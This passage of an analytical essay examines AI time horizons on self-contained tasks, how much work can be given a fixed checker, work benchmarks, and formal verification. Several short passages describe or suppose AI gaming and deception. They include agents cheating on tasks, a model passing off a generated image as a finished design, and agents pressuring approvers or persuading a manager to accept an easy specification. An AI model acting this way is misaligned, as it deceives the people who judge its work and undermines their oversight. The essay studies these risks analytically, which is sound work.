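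The time-horizon method works only where longer tasks are harder. When METR tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions about videos, the model did about as well when the answer depended on a long stretch of video as when it depended on a short one, so a time horizon for such questions would mean very little.

### Tasks that a program can score

METR's older suite combines RE-Bench and HCAST, two collections of research and software tasks, with a set of very short software tasks. METR describes the tasks as "self-contained and well-specified", so most of them are nearly closed.

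Tasks like these make sense because people and AI systems both start without knowing the project, and a task that relied on past conversations with colleagues would be unfair to both. Testing one model also takes about 1,000 runs, far too many for experts to grade by hand.

METR later enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks. It generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or an agent could easily cheat. These repairs were sensible, but they also made the suite less like real jobs, which often come with confusing descriptions.

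The number of tasks estimated to take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's horizons for six models. The first five come from the release notes for the enlarged suite, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
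|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

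In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2023, but the rate depends partly on the tasks, with horizons doubling every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the enlarged suite. The enlarged suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% from METR's first figure of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

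Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. Cotra notes that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours. With so few tasks left that the model couldn't do, METR had little evidence of where its limit was, which is why the interval runs up to 66 hours. Cotra adds that AI agents had already completed some jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. These were also very well-specified software tasks, like rebuilding programs in MirrorCode.

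In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the suite couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update published on November 20 by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish, measured in human working time, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

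At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the original rate. Going from week-long tasks (40 hours) to month-long tasks (167 hours) takes just over two doublings, so month-long tasks would arrive around the middle of 2027, rather than in 2030 as METR's original trend implied.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

If METR's human times were all too short by the same factor, every horizon would be too short by that factor, but the doubling time would still be correct. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time as well.

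ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in November to see how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. METR averages only the successful attempts, but if some people give up on a task after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than that average. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

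With a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a 2.3-fold error in measured task length shifts the date when AI systems reach a given length by only about four months.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, who finish faster. If it did, the trend might change. Suppose the times for one-hour tasks are correct, but a task that takes a strong expert 16 hours would take an ordinary one 32. A model that advances from the one-hour tasks to the longer one has then improved by five doublings instead of four, so progress is faster than the graph shows. METR also guessed the times for most of its long tasks, and METR's Tom Cunningham is concerned that if those guesses are systematically too high or too low, the acceleration measured in 2025 is wrong too.

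Fithian's October re-analysis found that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was unusually easy. Models took that step between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the measured growth in those years may have been easier than it looks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length, so this criticism applies much less to the growth from hours to a week.

Both re-analyses use METR's own tasks, so they can improve the estimate for tasks of that kind but can't show whether horizons have grown as quickly on open ones.

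### Where horizons are shorter

METR also estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were about 50 to 200 minutes in 2025 and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for tasks that required an AI system to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

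Screen tasks are mostly closed too. In OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. A model can therefore have a short horizon because it misreads the screen or clicks in the wrong place, even if the task depends on nobody else.

Self-driving was the only domain METR examined without a benchmark. Other drivers, pedestrians and the weather all affect whether a drive succeeds, so driving is an open task. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, far more slowly than horizons in the other domains. That might be because open tasks are harder to improve at, but METR had to use a different method for driving, and one product isn't enough to tell.

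Even within software, AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when it judges the whole result instead of using a scoring program. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

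The November update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing the evaluations was an open task, but scoring the arguments may not have been. If METR compared the models' scores with scores people had already given, no one's reaction could change the result. A task can need a lot of judgment without giving an agent anyone to influence.

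Models also do worse at ordinary work than benchmarks suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of the six lead its index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam calculates that the best models on September 1 had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models in both settings reduces these ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.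 If that is right, horizons on real work are both shorter than benchmark horizons and growing more slowly.

The exact ratios deserve some caution. Naam converted scores from Epoch AI's index into METR-style horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. Staff may also ask for things that no person or AI could do, while METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite.

Training could explain much of the gap between closed and open tasks. Developers can train a model on almost any task that a program can score, using the score as the reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. So models may be weaker on open tasks mainly because they get less useful practice at them, rather than because such tasks require them to steer more of the world.

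### What the growth says about footprints

METR chose self-contained tasks at every length, so their footprints would have been small whatever happens in ordinary work. Growth in time horizons on these tasks therefore isn't evidence that AI systems are reaching further into the world, or that longer tasks usually have small footprints.

METR acknowledges part of this problem. An AI with a time horizon of three years might be able to take over a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks had an AI system work with a person over several exchanges.

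Low scores on open tasks don't settle whether longer work reaches further into the world, because an agent that is bad at persuading people may still have a lot to gain from persuading them.

### Varying length and dependence separately

A better test would vary a task's length and the number of people it depends on separately. For example, an agent could plan hospital shifts. In the closed version, a file contains all the rules and staff preferences, and a program checks the plan. In the open versions, one or more department heads also have to approve it. Researchers could make the task longer by adding rules or covering more weeks. If extra approvals added time, researchers could remove some rules to keep the length the same.

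They could then add one term to METR's formula:

p(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) − γ · d)

Here h is the horizon with no approvals, t is the task length, d is the number of people who must approve the plan, and γ is the penalty for each approval. If β and γ are both 0.6, each approval halves the horizon. An agent's 40-hour horizon on the closed version would fall to 20 hours with one approval and 1.25 hours with five. If γ is close to zero, results on closed tasks are a good guide to results on open ones.

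Success rates would still measure only what agents can do. To learn about footprints, researchers would also have to record who the agents tried to influence and how, for example by exaggerating a staff shortage or appealing to a department head's boss. If agents tried to influence more people on longer tasks with the same number of approvals, length would be part of the reason. The department heads would have to be real people, because simulated ones would make the task closed again.

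Existing data are unlikely to replace this experiment. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records for properties of tasks that explain where agents do unusually well, and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses. Its author mostly blames limits in the data and method. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that the time a task takes humans probably isn't enough to explain its difficulty, and proposes tracking several properties together, including the combined cost of human and AI work. The number of outside people a task depends on could be another property to track.

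The experiment would need about 170 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 50% to 35%. One person attempting 170 forty-hour tasks once each would need more than three years of full-time work. Using closed and open versions of the same jobs would reduce the number of tasks needed, because differences between jobs would matter less.

*Benchmarking Real Work* suggests a way to collect hard-to-score tasks that takes less work. Before starting a real job, an engineer saves the state of the project and a rough description of the job. Afterward, an AI turns these into a precise task with conditions for an AI judge. The engineer can check the result quickly because they have just done the job themselves. If engineers also recorded whose answers and approvals they needed, the same records would show whether longer jobs involve more people.

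## How much valuable work can be given a fixed checker

Closed tasks, such as proving a theorem or rebuilding a program, can be very long. But if hardly any valuable work is closed, people will mostly want AI for open tasks. The share of work that could have a fixed checker depends on whether we measure work by number of tasks, hours, pay or importance.

Suppose three people at a consulting firm split a week's work for a client. Only the first task is closed.

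| Task | Hours | Pay | Importance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the client's sales data according to written rules | 20 | $600 | 3 |
| Write a report on what the data show | 15 | $900 | 4 |
| Persuade the client to act on the report | 5 | $750 | 5 |

The closed share is 33% of the tasks, 50% of the hours, 27% of the pay and 25% of the importance.

Studies of automation show even larger differences. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks take up 34% of all working hours. But robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

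Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to weight work by its share of the economy when tracking the best AI models. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, finance and software engineering. The share of work that can be given a fixed checker might be higher when weighted by AI revenue than by hours, because programmers and chip designers already use many automatic tests.

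### The nearest thing to an estimate

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the closed share by any of these measures. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest. It assesses how easily developers could build a software environment in which an AI learns a given task through reinforcement learning. It uses a list of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do.

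An AI model read each task along with the job title and first decided whether the task needs a physical body. The 43.9% of tasks it judged to need one scored zero. It rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight traits, including how cheaply software can simulate the setting and how well someone can verify the result. On the verification scale, a 10 means a program can check the result with no room for doubt, and a 1 means only rare experts can judge it and they disagree.

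The 10,045 digital tasks averaged 5.2 on verification, and three-quarters of them scored 7 or lower, so at most a quarter scored 8 or higher. If a task needs a score of at least 8 to have a fixed checker, no more than about 14% of all the tasks rated could have one.

The true closed share could be higher, because O*NET tasks are broad. A task like "prepare reports" might score 5 overall but include hours of table formatting that a program could check.

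It could also be lower, because a task can be easy to verify and still be open. Travel agents have the sixth-highest score of 894 occupations on the index that combines the eight traits, although they depend on customers deciding to book. Mental health counselors score slightly above the middle of the list, and their success depends almost entirely on another person. The AI model was also instructed to allow for methods that might arrive within five years, including better AI judges, so some high scores depend on checkers that don't exist yet.

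Weighting by pay might not change the result much. The combined index averages 34.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers, peaks at 42.7 for the eighth tenth and falls to 39.0 for the highest-paid tenth. Executives score lowest of any seniority level. Two other AI models ranked occupations very similarly, but all three models might share the same biases.

Other indexes of how AI could affect jobs measure different things. Cohere (2026) points out that the widely used scores from *GPTs are GPTs* describe what a model from early 2023 could do. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 O*NET tasks on traits such as tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down. Schaal found management among the most exposed occupations, while Tomei and Klein Teeselink put chief executives below the median.

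A direct estimate wouldn't be very hard to make. Researchers could draw 400 O*NET tasks at random and ask people who do those jobs whether a program written beforehand could decide if the work succeeded, and whether anyone outside the workspace would have to respond in a particular way. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on the closed share would be at most about 5 percentage points. If the workers also estimated the hours they spend on each part of a task, the researchers could calculate the share of hours too.

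### Professional tasks with expert judges

Benchmarks of paid work give indirect evidence, because their designers had to decide who or what would judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). The tasks include legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts, and take a professional about 7 hours on average. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and decide whether one is better or the two are equally good, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

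Arora reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals 70.9% of the time. That figure is a year old, and EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the 220 public tasks to rank models against each other with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the Elo system, a lead of d points means an expected win rate of

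1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is about 70% when d is 150. Such a rating shows which model does better work, but not whether a client would accept it.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, so a minority of large projects must account for much of the time and money.

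People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that the best agents automated less than 3% of projects at launch. The later scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last three models, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

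| Model | Share of projects automated |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

These are shares of projects, not of hours, pay or jobs. Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* against reading 41.3% as the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are so self-contained that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession.

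How long a project takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an AI can complete it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates rose slightly on projects that took people longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore doesn't describe this kind of work well.

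### Whether a program could replace the judges

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opens both versions of the work in professional software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted one threshold until the agent passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human judges had. The agent then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models correctly, so it could help track progress.

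The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge fails because judging the work takes the same computer skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader came closer to replacing people. It agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

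The bathroom project is open, even though the agent never meets a client, because nobody has written a test for when a design is good enough. Its footprint is small because the agent could gain only by influencing the judge, but the fake picture shows that even this can reward deception.

Some employers use a rubric (a written list of criteria), which is closer to a fixed checker. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organization's work, including graphic design and research planning. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye also note that AI benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. METR says that most jobs require dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score. Closed tasks are therefore probably far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary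 work.

### Code and research at an AI company

AI companies have good reason to automate their own work, and they can write many of the checkers themselves. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing. That figure measures the share of code, not of working hours. The filing also reports that code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, so much of the code is extra work that people might never have done.

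The figure also doesn't measure how much of the code a fixed checker could evaluate. Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the work, and code that passes its tests can still be bad. Maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench repairs that had passed their tests.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work.

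The gap between 90% and 26% fits the idea that companies can hand over closed work more easily than open work, but the two figures measure different things. If a person leads a project and Claude writes all the code, the project raises the first figure but not the second. The 26% also isn't a measure of open work, because Claude may have mostly led projects with a clear score, such as making a program run faster.

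*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can decide which of two AI safety proposals is better, a part of research that is hard to check. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. In a November rerun reported in Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

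TASTE is closed because a program can count how many of a model's choices match those the experts made beforehand. A program can't score the choice of a real research project this way, so that task is open. The project's value depends on what the experiments find and whether other researchers use the results. TASTE can therefore show that models have poor judgment about research, but not how much of research depends on that judgment.

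The human score of 77% also suggests that some of the experts' choices are debatable. A model trained with those choices as a fixed checker would learn the experts' mistakes and personal preferences along with their good judgment.

### How open work becomes closed

People can often turn part of an open task into a closed one by writing a specification, a precise statement of what the finished product must do. Suppose a charity wants a website that brings in more donations. The task is open because donors decide whether to give. The charity could instead ask for a site where every page loads within a second and nobody needs more than three clicks to donate. A program can check both requirements. But the charity is now assuming that a fast, simple site will bring in more money, and the program doesn't test that assumption.

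*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers through the screen, sets out two conditions that every automatic checker R should meet:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

Here E₀ is the state of the computer before the work starts, and E* is an example of the finished state. The checker has to reject E₀ and accept E*. The migration tests that gave full marks to an untouched program do not meet the first condition.

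A checker can meet both conditions and still misjudge other outcomes. If the instruction is to book the cheapest train to Boston, a checker that looks for any booking to Boston will reject the starting state and accept the right ticket, but it will also accept the most expensive one. *UI-Mate* therefore has a second stage that tests each checker against the instruction and repairs it.

Professional work usually has to meet many criteria at once. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), the score is the product

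R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K

where each v is 1 if the work meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. One failure makes the whole score zero. An agent that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, passes only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Programs check the numbers, usually to within one part in ten thousand, and the method allows an AI judge for free-form writing. But all 15 tasks in the paper's trial used only exact checks, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI judge would work.

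Writing a checker also has to be worth the effort. If a checker takes 80 hours to write and saves 2 hours each time someone does the task, it takes 40 uses to save as much time as it took to write. A payroll checker would easily be used that often, but a checker for the terms of a particular merger probably never would, because the companies negotiate them once. Tomei and Klein Teeselink make the same point about training environments. People will therefore give fixed checkers to a smaller share of work than they could, but that share should grow as AI makes checkers less work to write.

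### The falling cost of proof

A mathematical proof that software meets its specification is the strongest fixed check available, but until recently it took too much work for most programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites an older figure of about 3 person-years to prove the correctness of CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine code. For the core of the seL4 operating system, the proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines.

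In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof covers test programs that use a library for RISC-V chips and do one thing at a time. The proof shows that these programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

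The seL4 proof shows that the system's core does what its specification requires, while the new proofs cover selected security properties, so Claude didn't do the equivalent of 123 seL4 projects. The RISC-V proof doesn't cover larger inputs or whether the programs give the right answers. Still, few companies would have paid for years of expert work to prove even these properties.

AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to put a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* starts from a 2005 estimate that putting one page of an undergraduate textbook into a proof assistant takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof would need 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work. AI translated it in 17 hours, about 7,800 times faster.

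The saving in money is much smaller. A commenter on the post put the cost of computing at $1 million or $2 million, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. By that estimate, the AI translation cost about a thirteenth as much as a human one would have. Both figures depend on the guess that research is 20 times harder than a textbook.

The time needed to produce large computer-checked proofs is still falling. Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. The lab's researchers helped build Prove2Me, the platform Claude used. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved. Prove2Me fixed this by recording which theorems depend on which others. Hinchcliffe reports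 that in November about 1,000 agents did the same job in 30 hours.

### Who checks the specification

Fermat's Last Theorem states in one line that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries, so nobody had to work out what Claude should prove. Most software has no such short, agreed statement of what it should do.

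Even simple specifications can go wrong. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company also has to require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input. A payment system might need hundreds of such requirements, and a proof that the program meets the listed ones can't reveal that one is missing.

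Keeping the theorem statements in a separate file, as the Lean manual recommends, is a useful precaution. A person then has to read only the statements, which may run to a few pages. *Updates* (2026) gives similar advice, because newcomers to Lean may trust an AI-written proof once it compiles.

People can also test a specification by asking what follows from it. If a company's rules for booking time off are right, an AI should be able to prove that nobody can take more days than they have. If it proves the opposite, the company can fix the rules before anyone writes the software. Two teams can also write specifications separately and have an AI search for cases where the two specifications differ. Neither method reveals a requirement that nobody thought of.

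An AI can draft the specification too, but this creates a new path by which it could gain from influencing someone:

draft specification → manager's approval → checker → score

An agent that drafts a specification and later has to meet it gains by persuading the manager to approve an easy one. Bob raised a similar objection to letting Alice's machine suggest its own theorems. The company can reduce the problem by having a separate agent draft the specification, with a reward that doesn't depend on the later work, and by fixing the specification before that work starts. Producing the proof or program is then a closed task, but deciding what to ask for is still open, and the manager is still part of the drafting agent's footprint.

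### A hundred-hour project

A simple example shows what happens when AI speeds up only closed work. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 are closed and 40 are open. If AI does the closed part s times faster and the open part takes as long as before, the project takes

60/s + 40 hours

| Speed of the closed part | Hours for the project | Share of those hours that are open |
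|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 40% |
| 5 times faster | 52 | 77% |
| 20 times faster | 43 | 93% |
| 100 times faster | 40.6 | 99% |

If AI does the closed part 20 times faster, the project takes 43 hours, and 93% of that time is open work. The whole project is only about 2.3 times faster, and it can't be more than 2.5 times faster unless the open part speeds up too. If people also have to spend 10 hours writing and checking a specification, the project takes 53 hours, and 94% of that time is open work.

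One reading is that closed work is still very valuable. The closed part of each project now takes the company 3 hours instead of 60, so the same staff can finish more than twice as many projects. The results of that part are worth as much to the client as before. Some closed work also becomes worth doing for the first time, as the proofs for the 123 libraries did.

The other reading is that the pressure to delegate moves to open work. Once the closed part takes only 3 hours, doubling its speed again saves 1.5 hours, while making the open part 10% faster saves about 3.6 hours. The company therefore has more to gain from an agent that can talk to clients, win approvals or decide when to switch customers to a migrated system. In each of these tasks, the agent would have people it could influence.

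Both readings can be right about the same company. Anthropic already recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for "ambitious, open-ended technical work". A company that gave its agents only closed work would limit how far they reach into the world, but it would give up most of the time it could still save, and its competitors might not make the same choice.
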